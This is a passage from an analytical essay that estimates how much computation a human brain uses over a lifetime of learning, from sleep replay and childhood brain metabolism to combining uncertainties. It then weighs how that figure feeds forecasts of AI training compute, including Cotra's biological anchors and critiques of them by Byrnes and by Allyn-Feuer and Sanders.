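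There is also some evidence from people. The review *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* reports that electrodes inside the human brain have picked up replay during sleep, and that people remembered better the next day when the replay was stronger and more precise. Rasch and colleagues had volunteers memorise an array of images in the presence of a smell, and those exposed to the same smell again during deep sleep remembered more.

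The evidence has gaps, because an electrical pulse interrupts everything that happens during a ripple, which is presumably replay but may include other things. Not every ripple seems to matter for memory, either. *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations* (Deceuninck et al., 2024) found no harm to memory when ripples were interrupted in waking rats, though this does little to weaken the case that ripples during sleep matter.

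### Why replay adds computation but no experience

AI developers can do something similar to replay by running a model over the same data several times. Each pass, or epoch, costs about as much compute as the first but supplies no new data:

training compute = FLOP per example × number of examples × number of passes

Replay during sleep is like making more passes over the same examples, so whether sleep counts depends on what one is measuring. *How much data does it take to pretrain a (human) brain?*, an online estimate of how much information people take in, counts only waking seconds. One reader suggests in the comments that sleep should count toward training steps but not data points.

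The lifetime budget measures computation, so it should include the hours a person spends asleep. Forethought also credits a person with about 1e9 data points, one per second for 30 years. Because that figure measures data, it should leave out sleep.

Another reader in the same discussion says that the brain replays memories orders of magnitude faster than it experienced them. This does not by itself make the nights count for far more than their hours, because a faster sequence has roughly the same number of spikes in less time. In the recordings by Giri and colleagues, excitatory cells fired about four times as fast within ripples as they did over the first hours of sleep as a whole. The budget uses the average rate, and their average for those hours was still below the waking average.

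### Play, poetry and other idle time

Much of a person's waking time has no obvious connection to the skill a forecaster cares about. Forethought estimates that a machine learning expert averages at most 8 hours a day of focused learning relevant to AI research, and plausibly much less, since some time goes to subjects like poetry and history. Counting only 8 hours a day lowers the total by 0.48 OOM. This is a generous allowance, because it includes infancy, weekends and holidays and comes to about 88,000 hours over 30 years.

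A stricter critic could count only the hours a researcher spent studying machine learning. If that was 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, the total drops to 1.8e22 FLOP. It would be 1.1e22 FLOP for 3,000 hours and 3.6e22 FLOP for 10,000.

This count leaves out the earlier learning that anyone studying machine learning relies on. A student who opens a textbook at 20 can already read, follow an argument, picture objects in space and guess what other people mean, and much of that goes back to early childhood. Later learning is fast because it builds on these abilities. For example, people quickly learn to get around in virtual reality, which Byrnes attributes to their lifetime of experience in the real world. If only a tenth of a child's first ten years goes into building a model of how the world works, that is still 3.2e7 seconds, nearly twice as long as the 5,000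 hours of study.

AI training has a close parallel. A developer can take a general language model and fine-tune it on machine-learning papers for a small fraction of what the original training cost. But someone who wants to know what it takes to produce such a model from scratch has to include the original training. The 5,000 hours correspond to the fine-tuning, so they can't stand for the cost of the whole mind. (Even newborns don't start from nothing, since evolution may have given them a rough idea of faces and objects.)

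This objection defeats the 5,000-hour count, but it doesn't prove that every hour of childhood is necessary. A child could probably skip some play and still become a good researcher. Nobody knows how much could be skipped, and even a poetry lesson may well improve the reading that a researcher later depends on. The 8-hour figure is therefore best treated as a guess about how much of a child's time is unnecessary for learning.

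Counting all the hours also keeps the human figure comparable to an AI system's training compute, which includes everything the developer trained the model on, even poems and history. If forecasters exclude irrelevant learning only for humans, the two figures no longer cover the same kinds of learning.

### Does the brain run at one rate from birth to 30?

The brain's energy use suggests that toddlers' and adults' brains compute at different rates, which multiplying a single rate by 30 years ignores. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (2014), by Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues, combined PET measurements of the brain's glucose uptake with MRI measurements of its volume. The news agency Kazinform reported that the study had glucose data for 36 people and volume data for 402. Glucose use peaks at about age five, when the brain takes up twice as much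 as an adult's, according to Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014).

For the lifetime budget, the relevant comparison is between the glucose use of a child's brain and that of an adult's. The best-known number from this work is that a child's brain uses glucose at a rate equal to 66% of the body's resting metabolism, but that number is misleading here because it is high partly due to children's small bodies.

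Kuzawa connects the peak with synapses, which he says are most numerous at that age. Synapse numbers feed directly into Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate. Karbowski (2012), in *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains*, collected earlier measurements of synapse density and glucose use for three areas of the human cortex. The ratios below follow from his figures:

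| Cortical area | Synapse density at 3.5 years, relative to adults | Glucose use at 3.5 years, relative to adults |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Visual | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Temporal | 1.9 | 2.2 |

If each synapse received spikes equally often at every age, the number of operations would rise in proportion to the number of synapses. Newborns are below adult levels, with a little over half the adult synapse density and about half the adult glucose use in the frontal cortex.

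To see what this does to the budget, suppose that computation follows glucose. Chugani's review *A critical period of brain development* puts the high rates at ages 4 to 10, followed by a gradual decline to adult values by 16 to 18. A simplified version has the brain running at the adult rate until age 3, at double that rate until 10, and then slowing steadily until it is back at the adult rate at 17. Thirty years of life then contain as much computation as 40.5 years at the adult rate:

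3 + (7 × 2) + (7 × 1.5) + 13 = 40.5

This raises the total by a factor of 1.35, or 0.13 OOM. It also makes the end point matter less, since more of the computation happens early. Ending the count at age 15 instead of 30 lowers the total by 0.21 OOM, compared with 0.30 at a constant rate.

Glucose probably exaggerates the difference. *Glucose metabolism impairment as a hallmark of progressive myoclonus epilepsies*, a review that also covers normal development, reports that the brain uses only 25% more oxygen at age six than in young adulthood. If computation follows oxygen instead, the correction shrinks to about 0.04 OOM. The mismatch may arise because young brains use some glucose without burning it, perhaps as building material. However, *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations* found no support for an increase in such use during childhood. Karbowski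 suggests that some of the extra energy in the visual and temporal areas goes into growing the cortex, which would also leave less for signalling. The correction is small on either measure, so a constant rate is a reasonable simplification.

### Counting the same hours twice

A forecast can account for idle time in two ways, but using both counts the same hours twice. The forecaster can subtract idle time from the human compute budget, which makes human learning look more efficient and widens the gap between AI training and people. Or the forecaster can leave the budget at 1e24 FLOP and treat idle time as an advantage for AI, which can train on relevant material around the clock.

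Forethought takes the second route. It keeps all 24 hours in the budget and lists a 3 to 10× gain from more relevant data among the possible improvements on human learning. The low end comes from comparing 8 focused hours a day with 24. Forethought's example assumes that developers train ASARA with 1e28 FLOP, which is 4 OOMs more than the human total. With a threefold gain, or about 0.5 OOM, the possible sums are:

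| Treatment of idle time | Gap to human learning | Gain beyond human learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it in the budget | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Subtract it from the budget | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Do both (wrong) | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

The two correct methods give the same total. The error in the third row is half an OOM, but it would be 1.7 OOMs if someone cut the budget to 5,000 hours and then counted the whole cut again as a gain.

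If a forecaster removes only sleep from the budget, 16 hours a day remain, so going from 8 focused hours to 16 is a twofold gain. Listing a threefold gain, from 8 hours to 24, would count the sleeping hours twice.

If sleep belongs in the budget because the brain uses it to consolidate what it learned during the day, the threefold gain is harder to defend. That figure compares 8 focused hours with 24, which assumes that sleep contributes nothing to learning. If it does contribute, a person who has 8 focused hours and sleeps for 8 is already using 16 hours for learning, and using all 24 would give only a 1.5-fold gain. Similarly, a forecaster who keeps early childhood in the budget because later study depends on it can't also dismiss those years as irrelevant data.

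## How wide is the resulting range?

The lifetime budget can come out anywhere from about 1e21 to 1e27 FLOP, depending on the rate and the learning time a forecaster picks. Most of that spread comes from the rate. Carlsmith's mechanistic method gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, and over a billion seconds those rates produce totals of 1e22 to 1e26. Getting to either end of the wider range takes one more unusual choice:

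| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | Learning time (seconds) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 1e8 | 1e21 |
| 1e13 | 1e9 | 1e22 |
| 1e15 | 1e9 | 1e24 |
| 1e17 | 1e9 | 1e26 |
| 1e18 | 1e9 | 1e27 |

The range from 1e21 to 1e27 combines the extremes of separate estimates. No source cited here gives the whole range, and both ends are hard to defend.

The bottom of the range, 1e21, assumes a learning time of 1e8 seconds, or about 28,000 hours, which is 8 hours a day for nine and a half years. That is far more than the 5,000 hours a researcher might spend studying machine learning, but it still leaves out most of the childhood learning that such study relies on. The bottom also assumes the lowest rate of computation, which uses the low value for every input in Carlsmith's estimate. Someone might defend each of these assumptions separately, but the total is this low only if all of them hold.

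The top of the range assumes 1e18 FLOP/s, ten times the upper limit from the mechanistic method. A simulation would run at that rate if it updated all 1e15 synapses every millisecond. But a program can often skip synapses where nothing has happened, so the figure probably reflects how people write simulations more than how much computation the brain's tasks require.

### Totals that forecasters have used

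The totals in actual use cluster near 1e24, except for a much higher one from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). That essay defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less.

| Total (FLOP) | Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | Learning time | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3e23 | 3e14, if the time is 1e9 seconds | not stated | informal estimate in an online discussion |
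| 1e24 | 1e15 | 30 to 32 years | Cotra's starting figure; Forethought |
| 1e25 | 1e16 | 30 years | informal estimate in an online discussion |
| 1e30 | 1e20 to 1e21 | 30 years | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders |

Every row with a stated learning time uses about 30 years, so those forecasters disagree only about the rate of computation. The 3e23 figure is half an order of magnitude below the usual estimate, which is well within the field's accepted rounding.

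The 1e25 figure depends on whether one counts the operations the brain performs or those a present-day neural network would use to do the same job. The estimate starts with 2e14 synapses that each receive about one spike per second, which gives roughly 1e14 synaptic operations per second, a tenth of the usual rate. It then multiplies by 100 because the brain's activity is sparse (most synapses are idle at any moment), while current AI systems mostly do dense arithmetic, in which every connection takes part in every step. This raises the rate from 1e14 FLOP/s for the brain itself to 1e16 FLOP/s for an equivalent neural network.

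Differences in counting rules matter when comparing totals. Suppose a cat has 1.2e12 synapses and takes 2e7 seconds (under eight months) to grow up, and we count 100 operations per synapse per second. The cat's total is then about 2e21 FLOP, which is more than the lowest human total in the range above. The cat's total is higher only because it uses a different counting rule. By the same rule, a person's total would be about 2e25 FLOP.

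Allyn-Feuer and Sanders get to 1e30 FLOP by adjusting the rate upward twice. They start from 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s and add three orders of magnitude because real neurons are more complicated than artificial ones. Their main evidence is that Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate one cortical neuron. They add another two orders of magnitude because a neuron can fire about 100 times a second and, in their view, has to compute whether to fire each time, even if it doesn't fire. Counting only the spikes, they write, is "like estimating file sizes by counting the 1s". The result is 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s, which gives 1e29 to 1e30 FLOP over 30 years, and they quote the upper figure.

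The second adjustment is partly unnecessary, because Carlsmith's separate allowance for neuron firing already assumes updates every millisecond or faster in the more detailed models. The first adjustment has better support, although a smaller network might also have worked. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also say, correctly, that their rate lies near the top of Carlsmith's range, which they give as 1e15 to 1e21, but his mechanistic range ends at 1e17. Including their total would widen the range for the lifetime budget from six orders of magnitude to nine, based on a rate that few of Carlsmith's other methods support.

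The same essay contains an even higher figure, 8e34 FLOP. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from an estimate by the chip company Cerebras that training a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would take 8e26 FLOP. They multiply it by 1,000 for the complexity of neurons, by 10,000 because a growing person takes in more data than Cerebras assumed, and by 10 because they doubt that developers can leave out nine tenths of the connections without a penalty. They think this figure is more likely than their 1e30 to be close to the compute needed to train a human-level AI. It isn't a lifetime budget, though, because it estimates the compute needed to train an artificial network on a childhood's worth of data instead of multiplying a brain's computing rate by its learning time.

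### The two meanings of 1e27

The figure 1e27 FLOP often causes confusion because it can be either an estimate of human computation or a forecast about AI. The estimate assumes that the brain performs 1e18 FLOP/s for a billion seconds. The forecast is the middle of Cotra's lifetime anchor and includes a factor unrelated to the brain's speed.

Byrnes describes Cotra's method in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*. Cotra began with a probability distribution centred on 1e24 FLOP, whose spread reflected uncertainty about the brain's rate of computation. She multiplied it by a second distribution, centred on 1,000, for how much less efficiently an AI system might learn than a person. The product of the two centres is 1e27 FLOP. She then ruled out the lowest values.

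A summary by Epoch AI makes it easy to misread Cotra's estimate of brain FLOP/s. It gives about 1e27 FLOP as the result of "plugging in the numbers about brain FLOP/s" for the first 32 years of life, without showing the multiplication by 1,000, and then reports a final median of about 1e28. A reader who divides 1e27 by the billion seconds in 32 years will conclude that Cotra put the brain at 1e18 FLOP/s, when her central estimate was 1e15.

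This mistake changes the estimated gap between AI and people. Suppose an AI system equals a person after 1e28 FLOP of training. If a person's lifetime learning takes 1e24 FLOP, the gap is 4 OOMs. If the brain really performs 1e18 FLOP/s, lifetime learning takes 1e27 FLOP and the gap is only 1 OOM. Using the 1e27 FLOP from Cotra's forecast as the human figure also gives 1 OOM, but this is wrong because her figure includes 3 OOMs for AI's inefficiency, which the gap is supposed to measure.

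A smaller version of the same problem affects 1e25. Cotra expected a transformative AI model to run on about 1e16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. That is ten times her central estimate for the brain. She used the higher figure for her hypotheses based on neural networks and on the genome. Multiplying it by a billion seconds gives 1e25, but the result would describe a hypothetical machine's learning rather than a person's.

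### Combining the uncertainties

Multiplying the two lowest inputs, and then the two highest, exaggerates how uncertain the total is, because both inputs would have to be extreme in the same direction. Working in logarithms gives a better estimate. Suppose that:

- the brain's rate has a 90% chance of lying between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s
- the learning time has a 90% chance of lying between 1e8 and 1.3e9 seconds
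- each quantity is lognormal, so that its logarithm follows a bell curve
- the two are independent, so that learning the true value of one would tell us nothing about the other

The upper limit of 1.3e9 seconds is about 41 years. If the brain's computation scales with its glucose use, the first 30 years of life involve about as much computation as 41 years at the adult rate.

Multiplying the two low ends together, and the two high ends together, gives a range of 1e21 to 1.3e26 FLOP, which is 5.1 OOMs wide. But each input has only a 5% chance of falling below its low end, so the chance that both do is 1 in 400.

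The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and when two independent quantities add, their variances add too. (Variance is a measure of spread, equal to the square of the standard deviation.) For bell curves, the width of a 90% interval is proportional to the standard deviation, so the widths combine like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle:

width for the rate = 17 − 13 = 4.0 OOMs

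width for the time = log10(1.3e9) − log10(1e8) = 9.11 − 8 = 1.11 OOMs

width for the total = √(4.0² + 1.11²) = √17.2 ≈ 4.15 OOMs

The 90% interval for the total therefore runs from 3e21 to 4.3e25 FLOP, which is about 4 OOMs wide rather than 5. Its midpoint, 3.6e23, is a little below 1e24 because the assumed interval for the learning time extends much further below a billion seconds than above it.

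Uncertainty in the rate accounts for 16 of the 17.2 units of squared width, or 93% of the variance. Research on childhood and sleep can therefore narrow the total only slightly. Knowing the learning time exactly would shrink the interval from 4.15 OOMs to 4.0. Narrowing the rate to between 1e14 and 1e16 FLOP/s, with the learning time as uncertain as before, would shrink it to 2.3.

Independence is the most doubtful assumption. The same attitude can affect the numbers a forecaster chooses for both the brain's computing speed and the time people take to learn, even though the two quantities probably have little to do with each other. Someone who counts only the operations that matter for thinking may also count only the hours that matter for work. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms, the interval widens to 4.7 OOMs, and with a perfect correlation it returns to 5.1.

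### Why this is not a confidence interval

A 90% confidence interval is calculated from sample data, using a procedure that would capture the true value in 90% of repeated samples. Nobody has sampled the FLOP/s of brains, and the 90% in the example above is an assumption that makes the arithmetic possible. Carlsmith attached no such probability to his range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

His actual probability statements are also hard to convert into an interval. If we treat them as exact, with a median requirement of 1e15 FLOP/s and a 10% chance that it exceeds 1e21, a fitted lognormal distribution gives a 90% interval of about 2e7 to 5e22 FLOP/s. The lower end is five million times slower than a single V100 chip, which no one proposes as a match for the brain. His statements set only loose limits on the requirement, and the uncertainty seems to be much greater above 1e15 than below it, so a lognormal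 distribution, which is symmetric on a log scale, describes his beliefs poorly.

Forecasters face a similar difficulty with other inputs to these models. One of the researchers behind Forethought's forecast said in an online discussion that he estimated the limits of software by asking people what improvements were possible and how big they guessed the gains would be. He agreed it was "totally fair" to say the real uncertainty is far greater than the range in the group's simulations, which run the model many times with randomly drawn inputs. A range built from guesses mostly reflects how much the people asked disagree, and they may all be wrong in the same direction.

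Some of the spread would remain even if neuroscientists knew everything about the brain. A forecaster who knew how many spikes cross its synapses each second would still have to decide whether to treat those spikes as sparse or dense arithmetic, and whether an hour of play counts as an hour of learning. It therefore makes more sense to state the compute rate and learning time next to any total than to look for the one correct number in the range.

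### Why the low end is not a minimum

The 1e21 FLOP figure counts the computation the brain uses. As with Carlsmith's brick bridge, we can't infer from it how much less computation a different method might need to produce a human-level mind.

Byrnes illustrates this in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* with the central pattern generator, a circuit that produces a repeating rhythm. A simple one might have 30 neurons that pass a wave of activity around a loop. A programmer could reproduce it by simulating all 30 neurons and their connections, or by writing a single line of code that calculates a sine wave, which takes far less computation. Byrnes adds that silicon chips are perhaps ten million times faster than neurons at each step, so programmers can use methods with long chains of steps that a brain could never carry out in time.

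The example shows large savings only for one small circuit whose purpose is understood. Similar savings may not be possible for reasoning or language, where nobody knows what the equivalent of the sine wave would be. Byrnes's argument depends on people eventually discovering the brain's learning algorithm and programming it directly. If they never do, they may be unable to use the shortcut even though it exists.

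The high end is not a ceiling either, because developers can always use a method that wastes computation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain's rate far above the usual figure, but they still give only an 80% chance that the rate needed to run an AGI will be within four orders of magnitude of it. Their interval spans eight orders of magnitude, twice the width of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, and it covers only the difference between the brain's rate and the rate a machine would need.

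## Does the budget show what human-level AI should cost to train?

If a person becomes competent on about 1e24 FLOP, developers might hope to train an equally capable AI system with about the same amount. In 2020, Cotra included this idea among six hypotheses about how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with that year's algorithms, plus whatever researchers could add in two to five years. Her lifetime anchor hypothesis assumes that those methods match the efficiency of human learning to within a constant factor. She gave it a 5% chance of being right, and its central estimate was still 10,000 times the human figure.

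### How 1e24 became 1e28

Cotra first estimated 1e27 FLOP, multiplying the human total of 1e24 by about 1,000 because AI systems may learn less efficiently than people. She gave even odds that this would be enough, but her probability distribution for the multiplier was very wide, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail on the high side.

AlphaStar's training had used about 1e23 FLOP without producing transformative AI, so she then set the probability of any requirement below that to zero. She left probabilities above 1e27 FLOP unchanged. In between, she cut the probabilities by a share that shrank steadily on a log scale. By my reading of her rule, this leaves a quarter of the original probability at 1e24 FLOP.

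The cut removed about 30% of the distribution, all from below the old median. Half of the remaining 70% is 35%, so the new median is at the old 65th percentile (30% + 35%). This raised the median from about 1e27 to about 1e28 FLOP.

The lifetime anchor is the cheapest of Cotra's hypotheses by a wide margin:

| Hypothesis | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 1e28 | 5% |
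| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome anchor | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | 1e41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | none given | 10% |

The "horizon" is how much experience a developer needs to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. It might be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company. In the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra said that her combined answer spans about 22 orders of magnitude. The lifetime anchor has a weight of only 5%, so it has little effect on the middle of that range.

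### Why she multiplied by 1,000

Cotra chose the multiplier "somewhat arbitrarily", but she had several reasons for making it large. The most concrete was how much data existing AI systems had used. OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota, had about 200 lifetimes of practice, and AlphaStar had about 10,000. None of these systems was close to transformative, and she saw no reason why a more capable one would need less data.

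Model size also raises the compute needed for training. A neural network that does more computation per second usually has more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and therefore needs more data. A model that takes ten times as much compute to run may thus take about 100 times as much to train. For her other hypotheses, Cotra assumed that a transformative model would run on about ten times the brain's FLOP/s, which alone would justify a multiplier of about 100.

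Cotra also drew on Christiano's comparisons of human technologies with their natural counterparts. The human-made versions typically consumed 10 to 1,000 times as much energy in use and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. She thought the brain's rate of computation was more like a running cost and its lifetime total more like a manufacturing cost. By that analogy, a multiplier of 1,000 is at the low end of the manufacturing range.

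Evolution may also give babies a head start. Even if researchers could give an AI system the same head start, they might need extra compute to find out how.

The hypothesis also conflicts with the formula that Cotra used for neural networks:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × seconds per example × number of examples

She estimated the number of examples as 1,700 × (parameters)^0.8. Her central case is a model with 3e14 parameters that runs on 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. Even if each example lasts only one second, the formula gives a total far above the human one (the calculations with this formula are mine):

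1e16 × 1 × 1,700 × (3e14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5e30 FLOP

That is more than six orders of magnitude above 1e24. The number of examples is about 6.5e14, whereas a person who gets one example per second has 1e9 of them by the age of 32. If the formula holds for models of that size, people need several hundred thousand times less data than a neural network of similar scale.

To get down to the human figure, the model has to be much smaller. With 1e11 parameters, 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and ten seconds per example, the formula gives:

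1e11 × 10 × 1,700 × (1e11)^0.8 ≈ 1.1e24 FLOP

Cotra thought the lifetime anchor would most plausibly be right if a small model trained on short examples were enough, but she considered this quite unlikely. By her estimates, such a model would do a tenth as much computation as a mouse's brain. The alternative was a large model that learned from far less data than the trend predicted, and she knew of no plausible way to develop one quickly.

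She also thought that companies' failure to build transformative AI was evidence against the lifetime anchor. AlphaStar cost around $1 million to train. If the anchor were right, there would have been a good chance of getting transformative AI for $30 million to $1 billion, which several companies could have paid. That none had done so is strong evidence against the claim that 1e24 FLOP was enough with 2020 methods. It is weaker evidence against 1e27 FLOP, because a company would have had to spend far more than anyone had before, with no guarantee of success.

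### Does the multiplier count the same inefficiency twice?

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes objects that the comparison with natural artefacts counts the inefficiency of human technology twice. Carlsmith translated what neurons do into computer operations, and forecasters price those operations at what computers cost. The estimate therefore already includes any inefficiency from using silicon instead of cells.

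He illustrates this with electricity. Suppose a computer gets 5e9 FLOP from each joule of energy. Running 1e15 FLOP/s then takes:

1e15 FLOP/s ÷ 5e9 FLOP per joule = 200,000 watts

The computer uses 200,000 watts and the brain uses about 20, so the computer is 10,000 times less energy-efficient. It would be a mistake to raise the estimate to 200 million watts on the grounds that human artefacts are generally 1,000 times less efficient than natural ones, because the 200,000 watts already describe a human artefact. Byrnes thinks Cotra's comparison contains the same mistake, with FLOP in place of watts.

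He is right that poor hardware gives no reason to raise a FLOP count. But the comparison can also be read as a claim that people may design worse learning algorithms than evolution did, just as they build worse versions of other natural things. Carlsmith's estimate doesn't cover that possibility, because he assumed the right software. The point about hardware also doesn't affect the data argument. GPT-3 needed 100 lifetimes of text because of how it learned, and would have needed as much on any chip.

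Byrnes answers the data argument by assuming that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks, that people could understand it, and that they will eventually discover it. An AI system that used this algorithm would presumably need about as much data as a person does. He says he doesn't "exactly believe" these assumptions, but he adopts them to see what would follow.

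If they are true, a multiplier of 1 is the worst case, since programmers could always simulate the neurons one by one. They could probably do much better by programming the algorithm directly, just as a single line of code can replace Byrnes's 30-neuron rhythm circuit. Byrnes therefore expects a multiplier well below 1 once engineers have had a few years to improve the first versions. He also thinks there is a more than 25% chance that training such a system would cost less than $10 million.

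So Cotra and Byrnes disagree less than the gap between their numbers would imply. Her 1e28 is the compute needed for training with methods that researchers had in 2020 or could soon develop, while his figure of 1e24 or less is the compute needed after a discovery that nobody has made. Forecasts of how far software could eventually improve should use something closer to his figure, but it is of little use to a company planning its next training run.

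Epoch AI made a similar upward adjustment in *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, but for running AI systems, not training them. For the tasks that are hardest to automate, Epoch's researchers started with Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s, or about 3e22 FLOP a year. They raised this by one to two OOMs, to 1e24 FLOP a year, on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. The result is about 3e16 FLOP/s, 30 times Carlsmith's figure.

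Byrnes's objection seems stronger here than against Cotra, because the brain's efficiency is the only reason *GATE* gives for the increase. The increase could still be defended as an allowance for imperfect software, and *GATE* puts two OOMs of uncertainty on either side of it. The result matches the lifetime budget only by coincidence, since one figure is the compute for a year of work and the other is the compute for a whole upbringing. *GATE*'s central value for the compute needed to train an AI that can do every task is about 3e36 FLOP, which comes from Cotra's combined estimate and is more than 12 OOMs above the lifetime total.

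### Did evolution do most of the training?

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, whereas an AI model usually starts as random numbers. If human intelligence comes mostly from evolution, the lifetime budget covers only the last part of training, which used the least compute. Comparing that budget with a full AI training run would then make the AI look less efficient than it is.

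Cotra's evolution anchor is an attempt to count the rest. She assumed that nervous systems have existed for about 1e16 seconds, and that a typical ancestor was a tiny animal like a nematode worm, with a brain running at about 1e4 FLOP/s. About 1e21 such animals would have been alive at any time:

1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s = 1e25 FLOP/s

1e25 FLOP/s × 1e16 seconds = 1e41 FLOP

This is 1e17 times the lifetime budget, so adding the lifetime budget to it makes practically no difference. The worms have a large effect on the total. By the same method, the combined figure for everyone alive in 2020 is about 7e24 FLOP/s, slightly less than for the nematodes.

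But 1e41 FLOP is a poor guide to what an efficient designer would need. Cotra pointed out that food and space limit animal populations, and that nothing keeps them small to save computation. Survival is also a very noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal can easily die by accident. By the figures above, AlphaStar's whole training run used as much computation as evolution performed in about a hundredth of a second. If AI training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons. Cotra thought there was a 90% chance that 1e41 FLOP or less would be enough, even with 2020 methods.

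The main reply to the evolution objection is that the genome is too small to specify the strength of each synapse in advance. Each base pair in human DNA can take one of four values, which is two bits, and the whole genome comes to about 6e9 bits, or 750 megabytes. If each of the brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses stores one byte, as in Carlsmith's rough estimate, an adult brain holds at least 100,000 times as much information as the genome. Most of the detail in an adult brain therefore has to come from growth and experience, and the genome contributes a set of rules for building a brain that can learn.

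Byrnes compares the genome to the source code of a machine-learning program, evolution to the researchers who write the code, and a human lifetime to the training run. A program's training compute doesn't include the thinking that went into its code, so on this analogy an AI training run should be compared with the total compute of a human lifetime.

The size of the genome does show that evolution passed on very little learned detail. It doesn't show that the little it passed on was cheap to find, because a short program can take an enormous search to discover. Cotra's genome anchor makes this clear. She supposed that a transformative model needs only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, but that each example lasts about five years (1.6e8 seconds), because evolution needed whole lives to find out which animals learned well. A simplified version with one example per parameter gives:

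7.5e8 examples × 1.6e8 seconds × 1e16 FLOP per subjective second = 1.2e33 FLOP

Her own median was 3e33. So the small genome brings the estimate down from 1e41 to about 1e33, which is still a billion times the lifetime budget. To reach 1e24, people would have to find a good learning algorithm by understanding the problem, without repeating evolution's search.

Cotra doubted that they would do this soon. Researchers had used the same basic training method, stochastic gradient descent, for decades without making it dramatically better at learning from few examples. She expected developers to instead use this inefficient method to train a model that could then learn new things efficiently by itself, which is called meta-learning. This training would be a search like evolution's, but it would use far less compute.

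According to Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and a prominent critic of Cotra's approach, thought the right comparison for training was somewhere between evolution, in which blind chance eventually finds good things, and a human childhood, in which an intelligent mind learns as much as it can from its experience. He expected new methods to make AI training less like evolution and more like childhood.

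If the genome is like source code, 1e24 FLOP is a realistic target for every training run once someone has written the equivalent code. If evolution did much of the training, 1e24 FLOP covers only the step from a very good starting point to an adult mind, and whoever creates the first such starting point will need more compute. They would have to create it only once, though, because developers can copy it like any other file, much as every baby inherits the results of evolution. Later training runs might then come close to 1e24 FLOP even if the first one used vastly more.

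### What it means that AI training passed 1e24 FLOP

Developers passed the usual estimate of human lifetime learning compute years ago. Google's language model PaLM used about 2.5e24 FLOP, as Epoch AI noted in 2022, and Gemini Ultra, which *GATE* lists as the largest training run at the time of writing, used about 5e25. PaLM did not match an educated adult, so two and a half human lifetimes of compute were not enough with the architecture and data that Google used.

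Even this modest conclusion depends on the estimate of human lifetime compute. If the brain runs at 1e17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, a lifetime comes to 1e26 FLOP, and training PaLM took only a fortieth of that. PaLM's failure to match a person would then not show whether its learning was less efficient than ours.

No training run can show what an undiscovered algorithm would need. When Cotra cited the lack of transformative AI as evidence against the lifetime anchor, Byrnes replied that "people can't use an algorithm that doesn't yet exist". A study that Cotra used for her forecast found that by 2019 researchers could match the performance of AlexNet, the state-of-the-art image-recognition program in 2012, with about 44 times less training compute. Someone who had tried to do this in 2012 with a fortieth of AlexNet's compute would have failed, and might have concluded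 that it was impossible.

The record does count against Cotra's version of the hypothesis, because hers was about known methods. Her 1e28 refers to 2020 software, so a comparison with later training runs has to include software progress. If software became 3.0 times more efficient each year, the estimate reported by Astral Codex Ten, it improved about 243-fold from 2020 to the start of 2025:

5e25 FLOP × 243 ≈ 1.2e28 effective FLOP in 2020 terms

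The largest training run had therefore just reached the median of the lifetime anchor (this comparison is my own). If the anchor were right, transformative AI would have had about an even chance of arriving by then. It had not arrived, which should roughly halve one's confidence in the hypothesis, from 5% to between 2% and 3%. The reduction can't be much larger, because the other half of the distribution lies above 1e28. The estimate of software progress is also uncertain enough to change the result by an order of magnitude.

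### Why the forecast came out too late

Cotra's report put the most likely date for transformative AI around 2050, but within a few years that looked too late. In a February 2026 review for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander attributed most of the error to the assumed speed of algorithmic progress and very little to the biological anchors. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, whereas Epoch's data suggested about 200%, the 3.0-fold annual improvement used above.

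She had warned that she spent the least time on this part of her model. Her main source was the AlexNet study, which found that the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because she thought researchers improve fastest on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks. Progress at the frontier turned out to be faster than on AlexNet.

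A rough calculation, which is not Alexander's, shows how much this matters. He describes the distance to be covered as about twelve OOMs of effective compute:

| Assumption | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to cover 12 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| As Cotra and Davidson expected | 3.6× | 22 |
| With only software progress corrected | 8.3× | 13 |
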